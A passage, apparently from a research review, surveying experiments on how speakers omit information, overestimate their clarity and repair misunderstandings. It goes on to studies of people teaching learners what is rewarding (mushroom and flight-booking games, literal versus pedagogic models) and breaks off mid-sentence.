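Evidence from pronouns is harder to interpret. Fukumura, Villata and colleagues, in *How speakers avoid gender ambiguous pronouns*, found that English and French speakers used fewer pronouns and more nouns when talking about two people of the same gender, where "he" or "she" could mean either. Speakers may do this to help the listener, but two men also resemble each other more than a man and a woman do, so speakers may again be reacting to that similarity rather than to the ambiguous word.

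### Optional words and sentence structure

Some ambiguities are temporary. Ferreira (2006), in *Avoid Ambiguity! (If You Can)*, gives the example "The team defeated in the Super Bowl vowed revenge." After the first three words, a reader may expect to learn whom the team beat. Adding two short words, "that was," before "defeated" prevents the misreading. Researchers can therefore test whether speakers will make a small effort to help their listeners by seeing when they include optional words like these. Ferreira describes the evidence as mixed.

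Ferreira and Dell (2000) had people read sentences and then say them from memory. In a sentence like "The coach knew you missed practice", a listener may briefly think that "you" is the person the coach knew. Adding "that" after "knew" rules out this reading, and so does replacing "you" with "I". Speakers added "that" no more often before "you" than before "I", though they should have if they were adding it to help the listener. They left it out more often when the next words came to mind easily, for instance because they had just used the same pronoun. The optional word seems mainly to give the speaker time.

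Arnold and colleagues (2004) tested whether speakers choose word order to avoid ambiguity. Someone who hears "Anna showed the letter to Tom to her mother" will probably think at first that Tom saw the letter. "Anna showed her mother the letter to Tom" avoids this misreading. People judging such sentences preferred the clearer order, but speakers showed no sign of choosing it to prevent misreading.

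By the end of these sentences, the listener knows what the speaker meant. Ignoring the ambiguity slows the listener a little but loses no information, so the results are weak evidence of how often speakers leave a listener with the wrong idea. Ferrell and Rohde raised this objection in *Seeing the moose with binoculars* and tested ambiguities that the rest of the story does not settle. Their 80 participants heard a one-minute story containing sentences such as "Zainab saw a moose with binoculars", along with a cartoon that showed who had the binoculars. They then retold the story, without being told to be clear, to someone who hadn't seen the cartoon.

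Speakers removed the ambiguity in 73.9% of 245 cases. The rate was about 80% for pronouns that could refer to either of two people, 79% for sentences like the earlier one about the moose, and 62% for sentences like "Every hiker sees a moose", which could mean one moose or many. For ambiguous words, Ferrell and Rohde report a rate of 70.6% but also odds of 0.62, which would mean a rate of 38%, so that result is hard to use. Speakers may have removed some of the other ambiguities by accident, because people retelling a story change a lot of the wording anyway. Even so, speakers who had just seen the correct answer in a cartoon left about a quarter of the ambiguities in place. Ferrell and Rohde suggest that speakers may count on the listener to ask.

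### How clear speakers think they are

A speaker who leaves an ambiguity in place may also believe there is none. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly gave 40 pairs of people sixteen ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun." The speaker read each one aloud, trying to convey a meaning the experimenters had chosen, and then guessed whether the listener had understood. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time. Listeners had understood 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two meanings. According to Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, 80% of these speakers overestimated their success.

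News reports made the speakers' judgment look worse than it was. Both Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, and the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, reported that when speakers thought the listener had understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. Schonwlad adds that speakers underestimated themselves in only 12% of cases. These figures are consistent with the totals only if speakers believed they had succeeded with 46% of the sentences that listeners misunderstood, and believed they had failed with 12% of those that listeners understood. When speakers thought the listener had understood, they were therefore wrong about a quarter of the time.

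Watching the listener for signs of doubt would not have helped much, because listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood.

Knowing what a sentence is supposed to mean is apparently not enough to explain speakers' overconfidence about being understood. Keysar and Henly played recordings of the speakers to 37 people who knew the intended meanings. These overhearers guessed that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true rate. Keysar and Henly suggest that the effort of speaking leaves people less able to judge the result, and that speakers give themselves credit for pauses and stresses that listeners miss.

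Lau and colleagues replicated the basic finding in a preregistered study, *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers. They tested twelve phrases with four possible meanings each. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express anger at someone's lateness or suspicion that they were planning a surprise. Speakers thought listeners had understood 70% of the phrases, and listeners thought they had understood 85%, but the true figure was 44%. The researchers then played the recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese and saw the phrases in English. Speakers overestimated these listeners' success too.

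The errors also tended to coincide. When the two people shared a language, both believed the message had got through in 61% of cases, and they were wrong in 48% of those cases. So about three messages in ten failed when neither person would have seen any reason to ask or explain.

In written messages, the reader can't hear the tone of voice the writer has in mind. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) had students send each other statements that were either serious or sarcastic. The senders expected recipients to identify the tone 78% of the time, whether they e-mailed the statements or spoke them. Recipients identified it correctly 73% of the time by voice but only 56% by e-mail, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though they too were very confident.

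The largest gap between expected and actual understanding comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford University. Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The listener heard only the taps, without the tune that the tapper heard in their head. Temple Law's *BRAIN LESSONS* reports that listeners identified 3 of 120 songs, although the tappers had predicted that they would identify half.

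| Message | Success the sender predicted | Actual success | Success from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with two meanings, read aloud | 72% | 61% | about 50% |
| Phrases with four meanings, spoken to someone who knows the language | 70% | 44% | 25% |
| The same phrases, played to someone who doesn't | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| Serious or sarcastic statements, spoken | 78% | 73% | 50% |
| Serious or sarcastic statements, e-mailed | 78% | 56% | 50% |
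| Tapped tunes | 50% | 2.5% | near zero |

These figures don't measure how often people misunderstand each other in everyday life. Keysar and Henly's speakers had to use the sentence on the page, when in ordinary speech they could have said "Angela had the gun". Lau and colleagues chose the meanings at random, so listeners could not work out from the situation whether someone was angry or curious. On the other hand, these speakers knew that every phrase was ambiguous, a warning people seldom get in conversation. Lau and colleagues think their results apply most directly to e-mails, notes and other messages where the sender gets no immediate reply.

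The evidence that speakers overestimate their clarity is fairly strong, since several experiments with different materials agree. Newton's result is weaker support because it is unpublished and because tapping removes almost everything that makes a song recognisable, so we should not assume that the gap is as large in language.

### Friends, spouses and strangers

In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) tested whether people are clearer with someone they know well, using 30 pairs of student friends and 24 married couples. Speakers read ten ambiguous phrases aloud to their friend or spouse and two strangers, with all four people facing away from each other. The speakers then guessed how many phrases each listener had understood.

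Speakers expected their friend or spouse to understand them much better than the strangers. Friends did slightly better than strangers, but the difference could be due to chance, and spouses did not differ significantly from strangers. Speakers therefore overestimated their clarity most with the people closest to them. But the couples' results come from only twelve sessions, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for spouses. In another experiment, which used objects hidden from the speaker, listeners were less careful with friends. They reached for an object that only they could see in 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger.

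Other researchers have found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. *How Do Friends and Strangers Play the Game Taboo?* (Pollmann and Krahmer, 2018) describes an experiment by Kruger and colleagues and a later one by Riordan and Trichtinger in which people e-mailed an emotional message. Friends recognised the tone no better than strangers did, but expected to do better.

Pollmann and Krahmer's experiments used a game in which players describe a word without using the most obvious clues. When players sent their descriptions by e-mail, friends guessed on average 0.42 more of the ten words than strangers, but the 95% interval (−0.19 to 1.02) included zero. Only about 14% of the descriptions sent to friends drew on anything the two had shared. When they played face to face, friends guessed more words correctly than strangers. Knowing someone may help most when that person can respond.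 If so, it would be unwise to rely on familiarity when a long-standing user writes to an assistant.

### What experts leave out

Experts may also no longer notice that something needs saying. Psychologists call the general problem the curse of knowledge. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* describes how people's own knowledge consistently distorts their estimates of what others know, which matters to teachers planning lessons for beginners. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom. But their experiment was about predicting what a mistaken person would do, not about giving instructions.

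To measure what instructions leave out, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared what each surgeon said with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the surgeons they filmed left out about 60% of the list, including 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The surgeons explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time.

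Three surgeons are too few to give a reliable rate. The list also combined several people's accounts, so it may include steps that a good teacher could reasonably skip. The researchers' interviews with the same surgeons are more informative. Speaking freely, the surgeons mentioned 44% of the steps, and with systematic prompting they mentioned 66%. They could put much of the missing material into words but needed a question to bring it to mind, and about a third of the list never came up even with prompting.

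Experts may also describe a task at the wrong level for a novice. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and relative beginners explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts' explanations were more abstract and had fewer concrete details. Novices taught by experts did worse on that circuit than those taught by beginners, but better on a different circuit. Leaving out detail therefore hurt performance on the immediate task but helped novices learn the principle, and a listener would need to know which goal the speaker had in mind.

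People are experts on their own routines in much the same way. Someone who has always flown with only hand luggage may ask for "the cheapest fare" without mentioning bags, because flying that way is so familiar that they no longer think of it as a condition.

### Why reference games understate omission

A speaker in a reference game can see almost everything that matters. If the listener might confuse two pins, both are on the screen, and speakers are good at noticing similar objects. A customer describing an ideal flight, however, has to remember that flights differ in price, stops, luggage rules and arrival time, with no other flight in view to show that "a morning flight" leaves out the price.

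The experimenter also chooses the target, so speakers never have to work out what they want. People describing their own preferences may leave out some information because they don't know it yet. For example, they may not have decided how much an extra stop would bother them.

In many games, speakers also learn at once whether the listener chose correctly, whereas a traveller who forgets to mention something may not find out until a badly chosen holiday months later. But quick feedback can't be the main reason omissions are so rare in the laboratory, because speakers left out very little even when their partner said only "okay", as in Engelhardt and colleagues' study, or was a photograph, as in Davies and Katsos's. The visible display is a more likely explanation, especially since surgeons mentioned a larger share of the steps when prompts also put the missing items in front of them.

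A program that took its omission rate from reference games could badly misinterpret what a customer leaves out. Suppose a booking agent starts with a 50% estimate that a customer cares about price, and assumes that customers who don't care never mention it. If those who do care fail to mention it 3% of the time, the rate for speakers with two similar objects in view, a request that leaves out price should lower the estimate to about 3%. If they fail to mention it 60% of the time, the rate at which the surgeons omitted steps, the estimate should fall only to about 38%.

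## Recorded conversation and fieldwork

The surgeons who left out most of the steps when describing an operation supplied some of them once an interviewer prompted them. Listeners often give such prompts in conversation. A confused listener can frown, ask "Which one?" or reach for the wrong thing, and the speaker can then add what was missing. A description that looks inadequate on its own may therefore become adequate with the speaker's later additions.

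### Sharing the effort

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) objected that theories of reference treated speakers as if they were writing to distant readers. In those theories, the speaker picks one phrase that should identify the object, and the listener has no influence on it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that a speaker in conversation only offers a phrase, which the listener can accept, often just by letting the conversation continue. Otherwise the two correct, extend or replace it until they both accept a version.

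Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggested that speaker and listener minimise the work they do together, from the first attempt at a reference to its final acceptance, whereas older theories had the speaker looking for the shortest phrase that was good enough. A rough first attempt can then take the least effort overall, for instance when a speaker has no time to plan a better one or can't tell what the listener will recognise. In one of their examples, a speaker mentions "Fords" with a questioning tone, gets no reply, tries "Mrs. Holmes Ford?" and then "the cellist?", and at that point the listener recognises her. The surname alone would have been enough for someone who knew the family well, and trying it first took very little effort.

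To study this process, they recorded eight pairs of students with a screen between them. Both had cards showing the same twelve tangrams, and one student, the director, told the other how to arrange them. Each pair did this six times, with the cards in a new order each time.

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
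| Figures settled by one description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
| Figures for which the listener asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Figures for which the listener suggested a detail to confirm | 37% | 2% |

One director first described a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the last round said only "the ice skater".

In the first round, someone who heard only the director's opening description would often have missed something useful, although some of the extra turns just confirmed what the listener had already understood. With those turns, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs made errors only 2% of the time over the six rounds. In the tangram game run by Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, listeners got about a fifth of the figures wrong in the first round. The comparison is loose because the 2% includes the later, easier rounds, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students could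 also keep talking until both were satisfied.

Their data support some parts of the theory better than others. In the first round, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each figure placed, but in the last round they shrank by only 0.4. If the words served only to rule out the remaining figures, the drop should have been the same in every round, so the pairs were probably relying on names they had already agreed on. Part of the difference was inevitable, however, because an eight-word description leaves little to cut.

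There is less evidence that speakers *knowingly* start with an inadequate phrase. No director used a placeholder such as "the whatchamacallit". Directors did sometimes extend their own descriptions without being asked, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say the directors realised the first version was inadequate only after producing it. The evidence for deliberately rough first attempts therefore comes mainly from other conversations.

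### Short phrases with a history

A short name that two partners have agreed on may not be clear to a newcomer. Horton and Brennan (2016), in *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions*, describe an unpublished experiment by Stellmann and Brennan in which people changed partners after four rounds. One woman and her first partner took 16 turns to agree on a figure, which they later called "the bell bottomed jumper". With her new partner, she went back to a long, hesitant description and offered "a candle" as an alternative. When the original partners met again, they immediately went back to describing the figure by its bell bottoms. This example comes from one group, but Horton and Brennan report that pairs often switched back this smoothly, which suggests that speakers remember which names they share with whom.

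Pairs can also leave out a lot of detail without first agreeing on names. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2011), in *Experimental Approaches to Referential Domains and the On-Line Processing of Referring Expressions*, analysed eight pairs who spent about two hours arranging coloured blocks on matching boards. Each person had instructions for only half the blocks, so they had to tell each other where to put them. Of 989 references to blocks, 44% fitted more than one block in the part of the board the pair was discussing. In the simple reference games, speakers left out a necessary detail only 2% or 3% of the time.

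The listeners seldom seemed confused. An earlier analysis of the same experiment by Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus tracked the listeners' eye movements. When listeners heard an ambiguous phrase such as "the green one", they looked at the other green blocks no more than at blocks that didn't match the phrase. Speakers tended to be ambiguous when the competing blocks were far from the last one mentioned, had not come up recently, or weren't useful for the next step. The speaker and listener had in effect narrowed the choice before the phrase was spoken, and the coding rule didn't account for this.

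Speakers can also add and omit detail in the same phrase. About 84% of the ambiguous phrases contained a colour word, so a speaker can name the colour out of habit and still leave out the detail that would identify the block.

### Instructions on tape

In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) measured what happens when the listener can't respond. A director had a model of six to eight Lego blocks, and a builder had to copy it without seeing it. In 28 pairs, the director and builder could talk freely. Half of these directors could see the builder's blocks and hands, and a low barrier hid them from the other half. Ten more directors recorded their instructions for a builder who would listen a week later and could pause and rewind the tape. Each pair worked on ten models.

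| | Building time per model | Models with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, director sees the blocks | 90 seconds | 4% |
| Talking, blocks hidden from the director | 194 seconds | 5% |
| Taped instructions | 245 seconds | 39% |

When directors could see the blocks, builders often asked questions without words by holding a block just above where they thought it should go. The director then confirmed or corrected the position, sometimes mid-sentence. When directors couldn't see the blocks, the pairs used about twice as many words (450 per model, compared with 213) and were almost as accurate. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference. People could therefore replace one kind of feedback with another, but this took longer.

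The directors who taped their instructions could not make up for the lack of feedback, although they knew that nobody would be able to ask them anything and could take as long as they liked. They spent an average of 274 seconds on each model. The number of faulty models per pair ranged from two out of ten to all ten, and the best taped pair was only as accurate as the worst pair that could talk. Clark and Krych gave the worst set of instructions to a second builder, who got nine of the ten models wrong. The instructions were at fault in that case, though Clark and Krych tried this with only one tape.

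The comparison probably overstates how much being able to reply helps. After each model, the experimenter showed the talking pairs any mistakes they had made, so those directors could learn what builders tended to misunderstand, whereas the taped directors finished all ten recordings before anyone built anything. The recordings were also spontaneous, and Clark and Krych note that professional writers seem to have learned, through training and revision, to do without immediate feedback.

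Most people who type requests to a program are not professional writers. A program that has to infer their wishes from one finished message, and can't ask a clarifying question, is in much the same position as the builder working from taped instructions. Reading a transcript of a longer conversation helps less than one might expect. Clark and Krych cite a 1989 study by Schober and Clark in which people who overheard a conversation misunderstood the speaker more often than the person being addressed did. An overhearer can't stop the speaker to ask about a phrase that the listener found clear.

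### How often people ask for clarification

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, counted how often listeners stop a conversation to fix a problem. They recorded families and friends talking informally in twelve languages, including Mandarin, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language, from eight language families. In 48.5 hours of recordings they found 2,053 requests for repair, about one every 1.4 minutes.

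The requests took the same three basic forms in every language. A listener can say "Huh?", which doesn't identify the problem, ask about one part ("Who?"), or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). Listeners tended to choose the most specific form they could. "Huh?" became much more common when there was noise or when the listener was busy with something else. On average, the request and the answer together were about as long as the remark that had caused the trouble, so repair was quick as well as frequent. Planning egocentrically at first does speakers little harm if a mistake takes only a few extra words to fix.

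The figure of 1.4 minutes measures how often listeners signal trouble, not how often speakers leave out something necessary. It includes informative remarks that the listener didn't hear, and excludes omissions that speakers corrected without prompting or that listeners worked out without asking. It also misses any problems that listeners let pass. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that asking can offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent, so a listener may pretend to understand and hope that the missing information will come up later.

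Misunderstandings that neither person notices are the hardest to count. In a recording, a reply that makes no sense sometimes reveals one, but if nothing said later depends on the misunderstood point, the conversation looks like a successful one. In Lau and colleagues' experiment with Mandarin phrases, about three messages in ten failed while both people believed they had succeeded. The researchers could detect these failures only because they knew which meaning each speaker intended.

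In the Lego task, all 28 talking pairs announced that they had finished each model, but 12 of the 280 models (about 4%) had a block in the wrong place. Neither person had caught the error, even with unlimited opportunity to check. When someone describes the holiday they would enjoy, there is no finished model to compare with, so undetected errors may well be more common.

### Information that people keep to themselves

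All of these speakers wanted their listeners to succeed. In *The universality of conversational postulates*, Keenan (1976) questioned whether people everywhere expect this of one another. She had done fieldwork on Madagascar's central plateau, and her chapter *Norm-Makers, Norm-Breakers* describes a hamlet there of 24 households. She reported that Malagasy speakers regularly gave less information than their listeners needed, even when they knew more.

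*Grice and Universality* (Prince, 1982) quotes two of Keenan's examples. A person asked how to open a door answered that it wouldn't open if one didn't open it from the inside. Another, asked where someone's mother was, answered, "She is either in the house or at the market." An English speaker would probably infer that the second person didn't know which place the mother was in. According to Keenan, Malagasy listeners usually don't infer this, because they don't treat giving others the information they need as a basic norm. News is scarce and valuable, and a person who has some enjoys some prestige as long as others lack it. Keenan added that people do share information that is easy to get.

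Prince replied that breaking a maxim regularly is different from not having it. English speakers break the maxims all the time, and Grice's theory depends on listeners noticing. She argued that the person at the door must have concluded that it *would* open from the inside. The answer doesn't entail this, since it would also be true of a door sealed shut, so the listener has to assume that the speaker meant to be informative. Prince made a similar argument about the mother, that a speaker can gain prestige by holding back only if the listener recognises that the speaker could have said more.

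Her first argument relies on a guess, because Keenan doesn't say what the person at the door concluded. Her second is also questionable, because I can notice that my neighbour knows something I want to know, and envy them for it, without thinking they ought to tell me.

Ameka and Terkourafi, in *What if...?*, present Prince's reply as an example of reinterpreting contrary evidence to fit a theory instead of revising the theory. They add that speakers in various African cultures value veiled and ambiguous speech, which would make plain speaking a local custom too. Prince's position is hard to refute by observing speakers because she accepts that people in some culture might *always* violate a maxim and still have that maxim, provided that listeners draw inferences from the violations. Refuting her would require finding listeners who never take "some" to suggest "not all", and Keenan's examples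 don't test this. Prince's defence therefore keeps the maxim as a claim about listeners but no longer predicts how often speakers obey it. The published summary of Keenan's article says that Grice's analysis remains useful but needs careful comparison between cultures.

Someone trying to learn from such an answer needs to know how common withholding is, but doesn't need to settle that dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that the speaker knows where the mother is, and that a speaker who doesn't know always gives the vague answer. Hearing the vague answer should lower the listener's estimate of that chance to about 17% if speakers who know are vague 5% of the time, but only to about 71% if they are vague 60% of the time. We can't tell from Keenan's "regularly" which figure is closer, and we have no good reason to assume that one figure holds for every community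 or subject.

A speaker may also hold something back to make the listener ask for it. Besnier (1989), in *Information withholding as a manipulative and collusive strategy in Nukulaelae gossip*, describes a three-step routine on a Polynesian atoll. The speaker leaves out a piece of information, the listener asks about it, and the speaker provides it. The listener has to join in the gossip to get the information. In a count like that of Dingemanse and colleagues, this exchange could look like an ordinary repair of an accidental omission.

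### Saying less to be kind

Politeness gives people everywhere a reason to be less than fully informative. Erica Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extended the RSA model to include it. Their speaker weighs three motives when choosing an utterance $u$ about a state of the world $w$:

$$U(u; w) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_{L_0}(w \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(w' \mid u)}[V(w')] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid u) - \text{cost}(u)$$

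The first term is the familiar one, which rewards the speaker for giving the listener accurate beliefs. The second term represents kindness and rewards beliefs that are pleasant for the listener, where $V(w')$ is how much the listener would like $w'$ to be true. The third term represents concern for appearances and is larger when the words lead a pragmatic listener to credit the speaker with $\phi$, the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker would like to be seen to have. The weights $\omega$ set how much each motive counts.

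The first two motives, being informative and being kind, can conflict when a guest has to comment on a host's cake. Suppose the guest privately rates the cake from zero to three stars, and the host considers each rating equally likely. The guest can say that the cake was terrible (true of zero stars), wasn't amazing (zero, one or two), was good (two or three) or was amazing (three). If the guest's rating is zero, both "terrible" and "wasn't amazing" are true. A literal-minded host would infer zero stars from "terrible" but would expect one star on average from "wasn't amazing". If such a guest cares only about being informative, with $\alpha = 1$ and no penalty on any utterance, they say "terrible" 75% of the time. If informativeness and kindness each get a weight of one half, and kindness is measured in stars, that falls to about 51%.

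A host who hears "It wasn't amazing" should think there is a 15% chance that the cake got zero stars if they assume the guest is being purely informative, and a 28% chance if they allow for that much kindness.

The third motive helps explain why people make such roundabout remarks instead of telling a white lie. "It was amazing" may look insincere and "It was terrible" is harsh, but a vague negative lets the guest appear to care about both honesty and the host's feelings. Yoon and colleagues asked people to predict what a speaker would say about, for example, someone's poem, given the speaker's true opinion and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. People expected speakers with both goals to use more negatives, such as "It wasn't terrible", when their opinion was low. The model with all three motives matched these predictions better than simpler versions did. However,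 the participants chose words for imaginary speakers, so the experiment is better evidence of what people consider polite than of how often they hold back in real conversations.

The same motives can hide a preference completely. A guest who says "Anything's fine" when asked about dinner may have no preference, or may badly want fish but be afraid of seeming demanding. The host can ask again, or notice which dish the guest finishes. A listener who has only the words should remain unsure whether the guest wants fish, because the guest may have thought of it and decided not to mention it.

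## Experiments in which people teach a learner what is rewarding

When a guest says "Anything's fine", an observer can't check whether the host has understood correctly without knowing what the guest really wants. Researchers who study how to learn values from language therefore assign people a set of values and ask them to communicate it. They can then compare what a listener infers with the assigned values, and test several kinds of listener on the same words.

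### Guides to a mushroom patch

In the experiment by Sumers and colleagues, people advised tourists who were picking mushrooms. Each mushroom was red, green or blue, and solid, spotted or striped. Green was worth 2 points, blue −2, spots 1 and stripes −1, while red and solid were worth nothing. A mushroom's value was the sum of its colour and pattern values, so it ranged from −3 for striped blue to 3 for spotted green. The researchers shuffled these values between participants so that a habit of noticing colour first could not affect the results.

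The guide saw the patch of three mushrooms that a tourist was about to visit. Some tourists would then go on to one or three more patches, which the guide could not see, and pick a mushroom from each without further advice. The horizon, $H$, is the total number of choices the tourist makes after hearing the message, so here it was 1, 2 or 4.

A guide could send either an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "Spots are worth +1". The model assumes that guides prefer messages with a high value of

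$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}(u) + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{later}}(u)$$

Here $U_{\text{now}}$ is the reward that a literal listener would collect in the visible patch after hearing message $u$, and $U_{\text{later}}$ is the average reward over all possible patches. The listener obeys an instruction if the named mushroom is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. It learns only the value of one feature from a description.

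Suppose the visible patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The model's equations give these average rewards per choice:

| Message | One choice | Two choices | Four choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Spots are worth +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
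| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best for a single choice, but only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom. The message about green is useless in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the best advice for a tourist with four choices to make.

The false message does better than the true one about spots because the modelled listener chooses somewhat randomly, and a bigger number makes it pick spotted mushrooms more reliably. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) introduced this kind of game and had already described how a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward may exaggerate.

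### Comparing the listeners

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online and analysed the 99 who passed the checks. Each acted as a guide to 28 tourists, choosing messages from drop-down menus, for a total of 2,772 messages. The guides never learned how the tourists did. As the model predicts, the guides mostly gave instructions to tourists with one choice to make and descriptions to the rest.

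The researchers then gave these messages to several modelled listeners. Besides the literal one, they tested pragmatic listeners that reasoned back from the speaker model to the values of the features. One of these knew the true horizon, two always assumed the same horizon, and one inferred it:

$$P_L(w \mid u, s) \propto \sum_H P_S(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the feature values and $s$ for the visible patch. This last listener takes an instruction as a sign that the guide is thinking only about the visible patch, and a description as a sign that the guide is thinking further ahead.

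| Listener | Average reward per choice, over all possible patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes one choice | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes four choices | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Picking at random would earn an average of 0, and always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. In a version where the listener also learns by trial and error, regret is the reward it misses by not always picking the best mushroom. A learner that received no message had a regret of 12.14.

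Learners that inferred the horizon did slightly better than those that knew it, at least for average reward. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not following the theory perfectly, even though the experiment had fixed the horizon. If a guide gives a short-sighted instruction to a tourist who has four choices to make, the form of the instruction is a better clue to what the guide had in mind than the actual number of choices.

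But the difference between these two listeners is only 0.01, and the statistical test treated the 2,772 messages as independent although they came from 99 people. The researchers also used the same messages to tune the speaker's rationality to suit these two listeners. The ranking of the best three listeners is therefore uncertain, but their lead over the literal listener is much larger.

Over time, literal obedience also began to reduce the listener's reward. In 57% of instructions, the guide named a mushroom other than the best kind, spotted green, often because the patch contained none. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them even after learning that spotted green ones were probably worth more.

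### When the listener assumes too long a horizon

In the companion simulation, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, a pragmatic listener that assumed too long a horizon did worse than a literal one. The table of messages helps explain why. A speaker with one choice in mind would be almost as likely to say "Spots are worth +2" as to give the instruction. A listener who takes this as advice for a long trip will conclude that spots matter more than colours, when green and blue matter twice as much as spots.

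With real guides, the listener that always assumed four choices earned 0.91, still more than the literal listener's 0.79. But only about a third of the messages were for tourists with a single choice, so a loss on those messages might not show in the average. Real guides also rarely exaggerated, which removed one source of error.

### How the guides departed from the model

People almost always sent true descriptions. They said "Spots are worth +1" even when the false "+2" would have earned the tourist more. They were following Grice's maxim of Quality, which the model had left out. As a result, the pragmatic listener gave too little weight to what descriptions literally said. After receiving the message that spots were worth +1, it still rated +2 as quite plausible.

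The benefit of pragmatic listening also depended on the kind of message. The listener that inferred the horizon scored 0.42 points more per choice than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 points less on the 1,569 descriptions. The gain on instructions is large partly because the literal listener makes so little use of them. A learner that treated the named mushroom as the best of the three would also have learned something about colours and textures, without assuming that the guide was trying to teach.

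The loss on descriptions may have arisen because the listener discounted numbers that were nearly always true, or because it took a guide's silence about a feature as a sign that the feature mattered little. That inference is roughly right when a guide says "Green is worth +2", because spots and stripes do matter less, but wrong when a guide says "Spots are worth +1", because the unmentioned colours matter more. The published results don't separate the two causes, though Sumers and colleagues recommend building in a preference for truth.

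The menus also limited each description to one feature, so even guides who wanted to be helpful had to omit three of the four that mattered. They couldn't add redundant words either. The experiment therefore tests how people choose what to say when they can say very little, but it can't measure how often they forget to mention something.

### Free descriptions of flights

In Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, customers could type whatever they liked. The pair gained 25 points for a correct guess by the assistant, lost 100 for a wrong guess and lost 20 for a request for help. Customers therefore had a reason to explain their tastes early, and some wrote long lists of likes and dislikes. Others wrote only enough to identify the current flight, such as "i like the flight that is $64".

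Lin and colleagues also measured the benefit of modelling the speaker. They tested two simpler versions of their program, which matched words directly to the preferences that usually accompany them. These versions picked the best flight in new sets 53.6% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the full program. The paper describes them as alternatives to the program that used only descriptions, which reached 57.8%, so the fairest estimate of the gain is four or five percentage points.

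An accuracy of 59.1% is about what a program would achieve if it knew three of the customer's eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five. Customers tended to mention their strongest preferences and repeat them in later rounds, so their words helped most at the start, while each newly chosen flight kept adding evidence about all eight features.

The program always gave equal weight to the two motives, identifying a flight and describing a taste. If it had known in each round which kind of evidence to trust, its accuracy would have risen to 62.9%. As with the unknown horizon in the mushroom game, the learner has to work out from the words whether the speaker meant them to apply beyond the current list of options. Lin and colleagues left this problem for future work.

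### Literal and pedagogic people

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: treating people as teachers when they aren't, or failing to notice that they are. They considered a robot that learns a person's goal by watching, and defined two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- The literal human simply pursues the goal.
- The literal robot infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
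- The pedagogic human acts so as to teach the literal robot what the goal is.
- The pedagogic robot infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts at 50–50 and sees someone take the pavement, a literal robot lowers its estimate that grass is allowed to one third, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. If a literal human took the pavement even though grass was allowed, the pedagogic robot is now certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden. This is the same kind of mistake as a listener makes by reading too much into an unmentioned price.

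Milli and Dragan proved that one mismatch is never worse than the other. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and pedagogic human, $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and $U$ for the payoff that human and robot share. Then

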